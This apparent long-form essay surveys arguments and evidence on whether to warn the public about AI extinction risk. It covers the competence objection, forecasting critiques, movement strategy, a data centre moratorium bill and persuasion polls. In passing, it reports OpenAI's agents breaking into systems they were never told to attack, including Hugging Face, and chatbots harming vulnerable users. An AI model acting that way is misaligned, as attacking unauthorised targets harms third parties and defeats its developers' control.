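Habryka complained that many outsiders who recognised the danger went on to make AI more capable. Another participant suggested a reason. In some settings, the claim that AI is dangerous may attract more money and talent than it drives away, since it helps a founder to tell investors that his product could change the world.

This is a serious problem for outreach to engineers and investors, who can quickly join or fund an AI company. It matters much less for most of the public. The make-up artist and the drivers whom Grace talked to could not have sped up AI, and about all they could do was vote, complain or talk to other people. Habryka mostly meets people who work in technology, so he probably sees an unusually large share of persuaded people who are able to do damage. Officials fall somewhere in between, because they can't build AI themselves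 but can fund it.

Besides the pandemic and the collapse of FTX, Habryka gave ChatGPT as a reason for pessimism. ChatGPT owed much of its success to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a system's answers and engineers train the system to produce answers that people rate highly. Habryka associated the method with OpenAI's alignment team, whose job was to make AI do what its makers intend. He estimated that it would probably earn the company more than $10 billion, and concluded that the alignment team had done about as much harm as any team there.

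This example is evidence against the competence objection as much as for it. Alignment teams are made up of specialists in AI risk, and many rationalists would have counted them among the most careful people in the field. Yet according to Habryka, they helped start a commercial boom. Another participant, who favoured stronger norms against working at AI companies, thought that most people who had worked on alignment at OpenAI had probably caused great harm. If both are right, these specialists increased AI risk despite knowing a great deal about it.

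### How much better the insiders are

The commenter admitted that rationalists and effective altruists had made many big mistakes in trying to reduce AI risk, and claimed only that people with less exposure to their way of thinking did terribly harmful things far more often. FTX is a difficult case for that claim because its founder, an effective altruist, took about $8 billion of other people's money. Habryka saw it as a warning about trusting people too readily, and now wanted to cooperate with fewer people. Someone who replied to him thought the warning was about the community itself, whose members had also failed for years to notice other people of doubtful character in influential positions. That person was more willing to work with outsiders than eight years before.

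The FTX fraud shows that effective altruists can misjudge whom to trust. It doesn't directly show that they reason badly about AI, because fraud is a failure of honesty. But anyone who wants to leave AI risk to a careful few has to judge correctly who those few are. Habryka said that his community had overestimated the integrity of both OpenAI and FTX. He also recalled that Yudkowsky had apparently been content for a long time with the idea that DeepMind should have a monopoly on building AGI.

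Outsiders also have skills that insiders lack. The commenter thought that the best government operations teams, which handle work such as hiring and logistics, were much more competent than the best rationalist ones. When a reader asked for examples, somebody described a government department that hired people within weeks by a systematic procedure, while technology companies took months and improvised, but that person knew only one department and one company well. The commenter also thought that academics at the Santa Fe Institute, which studies complex systems, had made about as much progress on alignment as the alignment researchers, without trying to.

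These concessions matter because slowing AI down safely would require not only clear thinking but also people who can draft a law that courts will uphold, work out what it will cost, hire inspectors and negotiate with other governments. A rationalist who has never drafted a law, however well they reason about superintelligence, could do as much damage as a lawyer who has never thought about it. The commenter accepted that large social changes nearly always require working with people who disagree on important points, but thought this was riskier than usual in the case of AI.

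People inside the community can also lower their standards once they start to campaign. One person who had read an early draft of Grace's essay later wrote that it had probably helped make slowing AI down a much more common goal, but that people who took up the goal often relied on rhetoric and violated principles the reader cared about. If campaigning has this effect, choosing careful people to run the campaign isn't enough to prevent harm.

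### Adding up the help and the harm

Staying silent about AI risk would not put careful insiders in charge instead of the careless converts described in the competence objection. Companies would still decide how fast to build AI, and officials would still respond to it based on what they had heard elsewhere. It is also too late to keep the idea of superintelligence secret. A long-time participant in the community pointed out that Bostrom's book and Yudkowsky's podcast appearances made the arguments public years ago, but was still fairly pessimistic about any further outreach that was not carefully targeted.

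It also doesn't follow that persuasion does harm just because most persuaded people do. The following numbers are invented and serve only as an illustration. Suppose that 30 per cent of the people a campaign persuades go on to reduce the risk by three units each, 50 per cent increase it by one unit each, and 20 per cent do nothing. If reductions in risk count as positive, the average effect per person is

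0.3 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = +0.4.

The campaign makes AI safer even though the people who do harm outnumber those who help by five to three. If each harmful action costs two units instead of one, the average becomes

0.3 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.1,

and the campaign does slightly more harm than good. The result changes sign when a harmful action costs 1.8 units. So the claim that there are more ways to do harm does not settle the matter, even if it is true, because the answer depends on how large the effects are.

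People also affect the risk before they hear the message, and these averages leave this out. Investors who have never heard of AI risk still fund AI companies, and officials who haven't still subsidise them. The campaign that left people at an average of −0.1 did some good if they would have averaged −0.3 without it. A campaign that left them at +0.4 did some harm if they would otherwise have averaged +0.5, although most observers would call it a success.

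The harm done by one persuaded person can outweigh the good done by all the others. If a campaign persuades 1,000 people who each reduce risk by an average of 0.4 units, it reduces risk by 400 units. If one more convert then founds a company that adds 500 units, the campaign has increased risk by 100 units overall. This is why OpenAI is the most important example for the objection, and why who hears a message may matter more than how many people do.

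The gains could be large too. One participant in the LessWrong discussion argued that if most scientists and policymakers thought the danger was high, governments could spend tens of billions of dollars on research into how AI systems work internally, and many leading researchers would apply to work on safety. Another replied that money helps progress less than people assume, and that funding a field too quickly fills it with fake work. Nobody has measured these effects, so both supporters and opponents of outreach are relying on their impressions of how people behave.

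### Critics who doubt the danger itself

The competence objection assumes that AI risk is real and that insiders understand it better than most people. Other critics of outreach reject one or both assumptions. They fear that persuaded officials will give up the benefits of AI to avoid a danger that may be negligible.

Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024), in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, describe the warnings of 2023 as a technopanic, an intense public, political and academic reaction to a new technology. They accept that AI can do real harm and that many of its critics argue calmly, but they object to a spiral of alarm in the press. In February 2023 the *New York Times* put a reporter's unsettling conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot on its front page. Open letters about extinction followed, and news outlets competed to make the most outlandish claims. By June the cover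 of *Time* read "THE END OF HUMANITY". Weiss-Blatt et al. argue that such language frightens policymakers into strict rules that could stop useful innovation, and distracts from other risks.

They list several signs of a technopanic, including religious language, references to films such as *The Terminator*, calls for sweeping controls and silence about the costs of those controls. One of their main examples is Yudkowsky's essay in *Time*, in which he wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Another is the editor Michael Cuenco's call for an indefinite ban on AI, though Cuenco wanted the ban to protect people's economic security rather than to prevent extinction. Most of the signs describe a writer's tone or the size of his demands, and an accurate warning of catastrophe would probably have some of them too. The complaint about ignored costs is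 fairer, because anyone who asks for drastic measures ought to say what they would cost.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, go further and ask where estimates of the danger come from. They say forecasters can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways: by counting similar past events (as insurers do with car accidents), calculating from a reliable theory, or asking people to trust their judgement.

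They argue that all three fail for AI. Nothing like human extinction through AI has happened before, so there are no similar events to count. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, similarly argues that AI has caused too few deaths so far to establish a trend, and that any trend would describe today's systems and not the future ones that people fear. There is also no good theory for estimating the risk. Scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to extrapolate to large ones, but the risk from AI depends on future inventions and on how governments respond.

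That leaves judgement, and people's judgements differ widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which participants spent months trying to persuade one another about threats to humanity, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predicting world events) put it at 0.38 per cent. A quarter of the experts said 12 per cent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero.

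A good record on other questions would not show whom to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they forecast. One always reports it. The other does too, unless it is below 1 per cent, when he reports 1 per cent, even for a one-in-a-million event. Under a common scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to tell confidently from their scores which forecaster was better. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate the risk of rare disasters ten-thousandfold for his whole career without anyone noticing.

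One of their readers, who thought the risk was low, showed how easy it is to produce such a number. He listed five things that would all have to happen for AI to take over, including that companies build AGI, that alignment fails and that no friendly AI stops the hostile one. His guesses of 95, 65, 20, 50 and 15 per cent multiply to about 1 per cent. Changing the 20 to 60 and the 15 to 50 raises the result to about 9 per cent. Another reader disputed several of his guesses, and no experiment could have settled the disagreement.

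Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They add that giving a high estimate has become a way to show commitment to the cause in the AI safety community. This also weakens the competence objection, which relies on the community's superior judgement. A group that rewards its members for being alarmed may overestimate the danger even if they reason well about other things.

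But Narayanan and Kapoor share the objector's worry about what officials do with ideas they only partly understand. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor say that is about a thousand times higher than any figure they would call optimistic. They think experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. Although they strongly disagreed with the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, they praised it for being blunt and leaving out numbers.

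Their argument also rests on the democratic principle that a state should not restrict people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. So the burden of proof falls on those who want restrictions, and governments should not restrict AI development based on these estimates. They added that restrictions would probably increase the risk of extinction, and promised to explain why in a later essay.

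Several readers objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restrictions would raise it. Another reader adapted a thought experiment in which a reliable source tells us that aliens will arrive in twenty years. We would have no similar events to count and hardly any theory, but we would not conclude that there was nothing to worry about. In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a product manager at the forecasting website Metaculus defended using numbers in policy, partly because they let people track who predicts AI progress accurately. This helps with predictions that can be checked every year or two, but does little for predictions of extinction, because nobody would be alive to check them if they came true.

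Since Narayanan and Kapoor wrote, AI agents have broken into systems that nobody had told them to attack, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. Such incidents are evidence that companies cannot fully control what they build, but no one can use them to calculate the probability of extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor still wanted governments to adopt policies that would do some good even if the risk turned out to be negligible. One reader replied that the policies should also help if the risk turned out to be high.

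## Intermediate strategies: speaking to fewer people, or about other harms

People who take the competence objection seriously can limit their warnings about AI risk to the experts and officials who seem likely to use them well. Or they can campaign in public about harms that people already worry about, such as lost jobs, and hope that the resulting laws will also make extinction less likely. These strategies can conflict, because a loud campaign about jobs makes it harder to negotiate quietly about other AI issues.

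### Keeping the subject among specialists

Anton Leicht makes the most detailed case against a mass movement in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, an essay published in September 2025, two weeks before Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Leicht studies the politics of AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. He thought AI safety advocates had credibility as experts and that much of the public already favoured regulating AI. He expected a movement to damage both that credibility and that public support.

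One problem was that a movement has to stick to its demands. Members judge their success by whether they get what they asked for, and many see a change of demand as a betrayal. But specialists still don't know which AI policies will work, and they change their minds as the technology changes. Leicht's examples were a pause at the level of GPT-4 and rules for systems trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, both of which he considered unworkable by 2025. Road safety campaigners can move from seat belts to speed limits without losing their supporters because everyone can see whether fewer people are dying, but AI campaigners have no similar measure of extinction risk.

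He also expected other causes to take over the movement. Warnings about losing control of AI had never become a popular political platform, so organisers would have to recruit people worried about jobs, the environment or the power of large companies. Politicians could then satisfy these supporters with laws that did nothing to prevent extinction.

As for credibility, Leicht pointed to a 2025 vote in which 99 senators rejected a proposal to stop states from passing AI laws. He believed public opposition had influenced the vote because politicians thought it was spontaneous. If AI safety donors had organised it, the proposal's supporters could have dismissed it as a paid campaign. He also thought opponents would blame research groups for anything foolish that protesters did, particularly if the same donors funded both. He preferred small organisations that speak for one group on one issue,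 such as Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against child sexual abuse material.

Leicht's point about changing demands is a good reason not to build a movement around a technical threshold, but it matters less for people who simply want AI development to stop. He wrote that AI safety had no goal as ambitious as Brexit, which had united people with very different motives. MIRI and PauseAI do have such a goal, a worldwide halt. Leicht (2026) rejected that goal in *Press Play To Continue* as "bad policy and worse politics". So he disagrees with them partly about whether a pause is a good idea, rather than whether a movement could pursue one.

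In *Seductive Salience*, Leicht (2026) accepted that some policies, such as large-scale redistribution to people who lose work, will never pass without public pressure. But he argued that safety rules for frontier AI and treaties between states need so much precision that a roughly right version may do harm. For example, heavy-handed rules could lead companies to keep their best systems for internal use, where the public has less influence over them. Once voters care strongly about AI, he expected politicians to follow the general mood and blame AI for any rise in unemployment, whatever the cause. He therefore suggested that AI companies and safety groups use their political spending to keep delicate issues out of campaigns for a time.

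Leicht admitted that the democratic objection to this plan bothers him. He answered that elected officials may try to solve a problem first and let voters judge the result. Much of government works that way, but voters can't judge well if donors have steered politicians away from the subject. The plan also needs companies to compromise. Leicht warned them that if they refuse, advocates will turn to the public and the companies will end up with much worse rules. The companies will believe this threat only if somebody is prepared to build the kind of movement he advises against, so his strategy needs some of the outside pressure that Elmore wanted.

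*The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy*, a LessWrong post from early 2025, takes the opposite view of whom to address.

The post relies on research suggesting that persuasion works best on people who know little about a subject, especially on the first attempt. It argues that advocates should speak to the general public because experts and officials have mostly made up their minds. It nevertheless opposes small protests, because people who first hear of AI risk from a fringe group may be hard to win over later. One reader objected that machine-learning researchers change their minds on these questions all the time. Officials have also shifted a little. The post treats the Trump administration as beyond persuasion, but the White House has since set up its hotline with China. The attack in July 2026 may have had more to do with that than any advocate did.

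Speaking only to officials doesn't answer the competence objection in any case, since officials are among the people who could pay for a race.

### The fear of crying wolf

In 2023, as scientists and company heads were signing statements about extinction, a writer on the EA Forum welcomed the outreach but feared that it had succeeded too early. The writer thought AI capable of causing extinction was probably more than ten years away, and perhaps more than twenty or thirty, but the public was getting the impression that it was close.

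The note described a hypothetical 2028 in which AI has brought benefits and some ordinary harms but has not caused human extinction. The alarm of 2023 has begun to look silly, much as many people came to see the warnings of collapse in the 1972 report *The Limits to Growth* as a false alarm. Politicians who staked their reputations on the danger are embarrassed. The danger is only then becoming acute, and leaders are harder to convince than they were the first time. The writer advised campaigners to say openly that nobody knows when the danger will become acute, and to work with researchers who study present harms on measures both groups want, such as outside evaluation and legal liability.

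One reply was that even if extinction-level AI took decades, AI in 2033 would be so impressive that few people would think the warnings had been foolish. The writer agreed that this was plausible or even likely. Another participant was less reassured, because people who benefit from impressive systems every day may conclude that the systems are harmless.

It is too early to judge a forecast about 2028, let alone one about 2033, but so far the warnings have not become an embarrassment. OpenAI's agents have attacked another company, and the heads of leading AI companies have called for slower progress. In ChinaTalk's 2026 interview with Leicht, *how ai becomes a political crisis*, the host said that public attention to AI felt very different from six months earlier. The note was more accurate about present harms, which have become the main source of public anger. Its advice about dates still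 applies, since campaigners who predict disaster within two or three years again risk embarrassment.

### Allies with other grievances

Alex McCoy and John Sherman want advocates to use that anger, and both explained why in Transformer's spring 2026 article *The AI safety movement needs normies*.

McCoy works on building a left-wing coalition at Humans First, a political advocacy group. He argued that Congress will legislate on AI whether or not safety advocates take part, and that the organised groups that do take part will shape the result. Safety advocates cannot outspend the industry. Leading the Future, a network of political funds backed by venture capitalists and AI executives, has reported raising more than $75 million. So McCoy wants advocates to ally themselves with workers, parents and residents, who can put pressure on companies and politicians by means other than spending. He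 thinks people fight hardest over what already affects them, such as their jobs, their children, surveillance or a nearby data centre. He calls these the symptoms and says the disease is a small group of investors and executives whom nobody can hold to account. He thinks people who fear extinction are worried about the same disease.

Sherman worked in television and video production for decades before an essay by Yudkowsky in *Time* alarmed him, and he now runs the AI Risk Network. Extinction is still his main concern, but he wants to lead people to it by "side roads". He imagines a family in Ohio. The father is uneasy about new AI policies at his office, a data centre is going up behind the neighbourhood school, nobody knows what the teenager is doing on ChatGPT, and the student is thinking of leaving college to work in construction. Each of them has a reason to join the movement. Sherman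 would like ordinary people to raise AI risk in their own communities, and he thinks the main task is to convince them that they can make a difference. If he is right, advocates should have spent less of their effort convincing people of the danger and more getting them to act.

Turnout gives McCoy some support. In March 2026, between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people protested against the AI race outside Anthropic's San Francisco office, according to Transformer. But Sherman's career illustrates what Leicht feared. The Center for AI Safety hired him to run its public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the wording and had meant that the public would want to shut the labs down.

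### Testing eighteen messages

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which subjects would move people to sign a petition or contact a representative. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three for each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they surveyed 1,063 people in the United States through online panels. They weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and vote in the last presidential election.

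The survey used a method called maximum difference scaling. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the messages, chosen at random, and the person picked the most and the least compelling. Each message appeared about 3,500 times. A message that people pick as most and least compelling equally often scores around zero.

Jobs had the highest average score. Messages about children also scored well, and their scores varied least with wording. Weapons of mass destruction came in the middle, and existential risk came last. Mental health scored badly mainly because of one message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme averaged about zero. In the detailed results, existential risk came last or second to last in most demographic groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24, although Trippenbach and colleagues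 write in their summary that it was the weakest theme in every group.

These results rank the messages but don't measure how strong any of them is. People had to call something least compelling in every question, so a message could finish last and still move many of those who read it. In an earlier survey, in June 2025, the Seismic Foundation, where Trippenbach and Scala work, polled about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland). It found that 57 per cent were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60 per cent about its effect on relationships. But around 60 per cent of people in various polls also say they are concerned about losing control of AI. The gap between jobs and extinction appears when people have to choose between them.

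No one in the October survey actually signed or wrote anything, either. In focus groups, people cared a lot about their jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, a study covering several countries, gives a stronger reason for doubt. People in the study saw competing political accounts of how AI and automation affect the economy. The accounts changed which policies they preferred, as expected, but made them less inclined to take political action. A message about jobs may therefore do better than one about extinction when the two are compared, and still not get people to act.

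Trippenbach and colleagues use psychological findings from other areas to explain why extinction messages are weak. People avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers that have no link to their own lives. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested these explanations on AI. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, is a possible counterexample because it mobilised people against an existential threat. They argue that it could do so because viewers knew the pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered bombed cities. If that is right, a serious AI accident could make extinction easier to imagine. Their survey took place nine months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so it could not capture any effect of that attack.

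They still want campaigns to help prevent extinction, and they hope public anger about one harm will produce laws that also cover others. For instance, after news of teenagers who killed themselves following long conversations with chatbots, legislators might require companies to test systems before release, submit to independent audits and protect whistleblowers. Inspectors who learn to audit a chatbot for its effects on children could later audit a more dangerous system. Trippenbach and colleagues concede that legislators might instead stop at age limits and parental controls, which would calm the public without making superintelligence safer.

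### Whether to mention extinction

Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, reject the whole approach. They consider it dishonest, and repeat MIRI's point that audiences notice. They also think it is unnecessary, since Soares has found elected officials more receptive to talk of superintelligence than of deepfakes. They add that there may be too little time to lead people gradually from familiar problems to superintelligence. Their main objection is that a society won't stop companies from racing towards its destruction if it doesn't know they are doing so, because the measures that prevent deepfakes, or even AI-assisted bioterrorism, are mostly different from those that prevent superintelligence.

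The charge of dishonesty applies to people who conceal what they fear, not to Sherman, who says openly that extinction worries him most, or to a union that really is worried about jobs. Soares's conversations with officials don't contradict the survey, because officials and the public are different audiences. An advocate could discuss extinction in a senator's office and jobs at a town hall, which would be risky only if the advocate denied at one meeting what he had said at the other.

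The argument about remedies is harder to answer, as it was when Duleba made it about mild warnings. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that the problems overlap somewhat and that pointing this out can win support, but they doubt that anyone will find an adequate response to superintelligence by accident.

Habryka, the reader of Grace's draft who disliked the rhetoric that came with campaigning, worries more about what alliances do to the campaigners. In his later review of her essay, he wrote that technological progress has been the main source of humanity's success, so people should need a very strong reason to stop any technology. He thinks extinction is such a reason. But the arguments he saw winning support were about lost jobs, damaged romance, copyright and disinformation, and anyone who accepted them consistently would have to oppose a large share of all technological progress. He was tempted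 to use them himself. He thought allying with people who hold these views was probably a good idea, but that it is hard to be in an alliance without confusing your allies' beliefs with your own.

He objects more to borrowed arguments than to shared votes, so campaigners could address his objection by choosing issues on which they and their allies agree. *ai safety needs a different kind of movement* suggests the concentration of power and wealth, which many people in AI safety fear for their own reasons. *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* is stricter, arguing that advocates cannot avoid the politics of computing power, licences and treaties, but that every opinion they offer on immigration or the Middle East loses them credibility with people who disagree.

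Data centres are a good test of whether campaigners can keep to such limits. Local opponents often complain about their water use. Some AI safety advocates think this problem is greatly exaggerated, and Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* supports their view. Someone who doubts the complaint but repeats it to please a crowd is doing what Habryka feared.

### One ban with several purposes

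On 25 March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act. The bill would ban building new data centres in the United States until Congress passes laws to ensure that AI is "safe and effective", share its economic gains and stop it from raising electricity prices (Shakeel Hashim, *AI populism's safety problem*, Transformer).

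For a while, everyone in the coalition could get something they want from the bill. Companies need new data centres to train much larger systems, so a ban on building them would slow frontier AI. It would also please residents who oppose data centres, such as the conservative farmers who fought one in Howell Township, Michigan, according to Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026). To keep development from moving abroad, the bill would ban exports of advanced American AI chips to countries that lack laws to protect workers and the environment, and to protect humanity from existential risks. A reader of *contra leicht on ai pauses* cited this clause against the prediction that a popular coalition would forget export controls.

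Residents who drive a data centre out of their township have won even if the company builds it two states away, but the risk of extinction is the same wherever it is built. Understanding AI notes that residents may lose interest in larger questions once they have won. A ban on new construction would also let companies keep using their existing data centres, and it carries the risk Elmore conceded, of a sudden jump when a pause ends.

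They differ again on what would end the ban. The bill does not define "safe". Congress could decide that AI is safe once chatbots don't harm children, displaced workers are guaranteed an income and electricity bills are held down. Many members of the coalition would then have what they wanted, and companies could resume building towards superintelligence. Conversely, if researchers did learn to make superintelligence safe, the ban would still remain in force until Congress agreed on how to share the profits.

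Sanders spoke at length about extinction when he announced the bill, but Ocasio-Cortez used "existential" to describe immigration enforcement, deepfakes and electricity costs. Hashim called AI safety "a very junior partner" in the coalition and quoted Leicht's warning that environmental and labour groups have larger constituencies and will prevail when interests conflict. He thought the bill had almost no chance of passing and criticised it for offering no route to an international treaty. Yet he didn't think advocates should give up on populism, because strict rules negotiated quietly by experts looked even less likely. If advocates join the coalition, they will need to settle what "safe" means early, while their allies still need their votes.

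## Can people be persuaded, and what do they then believe?

Polls find that many people fear AI, but most measure only whether people agree with a warning when asked, which requires no commitment. Someone who tells a pollster that AI could destroy humanity may say something else next month, vote based on food prices, and imagine the danger as an army of robots. Advocates who court voters assume that the public's fear will have some influence, but to test that they would also need to know how steadily people hold the belief, how high they rank it among their concerns, and whether they understand why the danger exists.

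### What Americans told pollsters in autumn 2026

The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 American adults from 24 to 28 September 2026 (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Sixty-four per cent, including more than half of each party's supporters, thought AI was developing too quickly, and 8 per cent thought it was developing too slowly. The margin of error was 2.9 points. About eight in ten thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers.

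People can think AI is moving too fast without expecting it to kill anyone. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, whose main worry was that self-driving trucks would take his job. He also mentioned *The Terminator*, but he did not know where AI would end up and thought he could do nothing to control it.

Public First, a London polling firm, asked 2,064 American adults directly about extinction in an online poll for Politico. The poll ran from 13 to 15 September, just after Coxon's resignation and Amodei's first call for a slowdown. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17 per cent said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk of this and 26 per cent a moderate one, or 63 per cent in total. Asked about AI development, 48 per cent wanted to pause it, 31 per cent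 wanted it to continue and 22 per cent did not know. So at least 15 per cent of the sample saw a moderate or greater risk but did not choose a pause.

These people may not be confused, since Amodei is also worried and considers a full pause infeasible. As The Blaze describes the choices, people had to choose between pausing AI and letting it continue unabated, so anyone who only wanted companies to slow down had no good answer.

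In late September, the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered voters about superintelligence, which it defined broadly to include research, strategy and persuasion. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58 per cent opposed companies building it, and 61 per cent thought humans would keep little or no control over it. In October, 62 per cent of voters told Reuters/Ipsos that AI could put humankind's future at risk.

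About three in five people gave the worried answer in almost every poll, even though the questions and samples differed. Critch seems to have been right that ordinary people readily accept a simple version of the argument.

### A figure that barely moved in a year

Reuters/Ipsos had found about the same level of worry in August 2025. In the 14 months between the two polls, Yudkowsky and Soares published their book, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, an Anthropic researcher resigned in protest, and the heads of the leading companies said they were open to slowing down. If campaigns and incidents were persuading many new people, the level of worry should have risen.

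Public concern was already high in 2023, before the larger campaigns began. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* cites an earlier survey in which 59 per cent of Americans agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. The two figures come from different questions, so they don't establish a trend.

One explanation for the flat figure is that many people missed the news. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious ran focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women reacted to messages about AI as they listened. According to *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), most participants had not heard of the Hugging Face attack, and many were horrified when they did. This can only be part of the explanation, because the attack and the calls for a slowdown were covered heavily in September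 and the October figure was still about the same.

The poll also counts how many people are worried but doesn't measure how worried they are, so someone who went from slightly uneasy in 2025 to terrified in 2026 would not change the total. Even if the percentage stayed the same, newly worried people may have replaced others who lost interest. Pollsters would have to question the same people again to find out.

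Most Americans already say that AI is dangerous, and a year of dramatic events did not noticeably increase their number. This steadiness is weak evidence against the fear that early warnings would make the public cynical. It also suggests that convincing people of the danger may not be the most useful thing for campaigners to focus on.

Counting the people who agree when a pollster mentions the danger may be the wrong measure. For *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, researchers asked 300 American adults open questions, and about a quarter connected AI with human extinction without any hint. The researchers call the method rough, partly because some participants contradicted themselves, and they do not think the 24 per cent means much on its own, but they think awareness is clearly rising. If so, the danger is coming to mind for more people, even though the share who agree when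 prompted has stayed the same.

Internet searches suggest that few people look into AI risk after hearing about it. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low throughout 2023, despite that year's open letters and the international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on teenagers who had killed themselves after talking to chatbots.

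### One evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Soares spoke at Harvard University for about 13 minutes on the argument of his book. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments he had collected from colleagues. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. Before and after the event, people could fill in the same anonymous survey on how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, if companies went ahead largely unimpeded.

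*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the median estimate rose from 50 to 70 per cent. This makes the change look bigger than it was. People picked one of seven ranges, and the paper records each answer as the midpoint of its range, so the median jumped 20 points when the middle person moved from the 40 to 60 range into the 60 to 80 range. The mean rose less, from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Of the 89 people who completed both surveys, 54 gave the same answer twice, 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it.

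People new to the subject were the most likely to raise their estimates. Of the 15 who had previously heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Only seven of the 32 who had heard a great deal raised theirs. None of the ten self-described experts did, and two lowered their estimates. The talk may have worked best on the people least able to check it, as the competence objection suggests. But a careful audience might have produced the same pattern, because people who already know Soares's arguments have no reason to raise their estimates when they hear them again.

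Newcomers also gained the most confidence in their estimates, 0.8 points on a five-point scale compared with 0.3 for the whole group. Kestin and Soares take the increased confidence as a sign that people really changed their beliefs. Confidence would also rise if an hour with a fluent speaker made newcomers surer than what they learned in that hour justifies.

The audience was very unusual. Before Soares spoke, 93 per cent agreed that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 per cent of American voters in a 2023 poll with the same wording and about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The median AI researcher in 2023 answered 5 per cent to a similar question about the probability of disaster. People who choose to attend a talk on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are probably easier to persuade than people who don't.

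Soares gave the talk and helped write the study, which is another reason for caution. About 180 people attended, and 40 of them answered only the first survey, so some who disliked the talk may have left without saying so. Others may have reported more worry because they thought it was expected of them. The second and last survey came at the end of the event, so the study can't show whether anyone still believed the higher figure a month later.

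### What short messages do

Few campaigns can give each person an hour with a speaker and a sceptical physicist. Most people come across the argument in a headline, a video or a page of text.

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* reports on a 2024 poll of Americans by AI Impacts, which called it small and scrappy. About 500 people took part in the main round. Each estimated the chance that advanced AI would cause extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven short arguments, rated it, and gave an estimate again. The average rose by only about 1.3 per cent. A fifth of the people raised their estimate, 15 per cent lowered it and the rest did not change it. One participant rated an argument four out of five but cut their estimate from 26 per cent to zero. Since nearly as many people lowered their estimate as raised it after reading an argument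 that AI is risky, much of the change is probably noise.

One of the eleven arguments was a dummy, which had the same introduction as the others but argued only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. People found it the third most compelling, though it was among the worst at raising their estimates. A reader of the results suggested that people were rating it fairly, as a good argument about music. Either way, a message that people call compelling may do nothing to convince them that AI is dangerous, which is a problem for the ranking by Trippenbach and colleagues because it is based on how compelling people found each message.

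In an early round with 40 people, AI Impacts included counterarguments under each argument, and three times as many people lowered their estimate as raised it. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates rose slightly overall. If a few lines from the other side can cancel the effect, a campaign that faces well-funded opponents can't expect much from short arguments. The opponents have difficulties too. When Engagious tested a message from AI optimists, its focus groups did not believe many of the promises about health, food and the economy.

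The argument from expert opinion did worst. It cited an expert estimate of about 5 per cent, and a reader pointed out that this would lower the estimate of anyone who had started higher. The average person had started at 24 per cent. Someone on the EA Forum suggested that non-experts should rely on the fact that leading experts disagree. That may be the best reason an ordinary person has, but this result suggests that it does not persuade people.

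The arguments that raised estimates of AI risk most were about familiar human processes getting out of control, such as people using powerful tools to do terrible things. Arguments about AI systems with their own aims raised estimates less. So people persuaded by a campaign may mostly come to fear misuse. OpenAI's founders also feared misuse, and in response they decided to give everyone AI.

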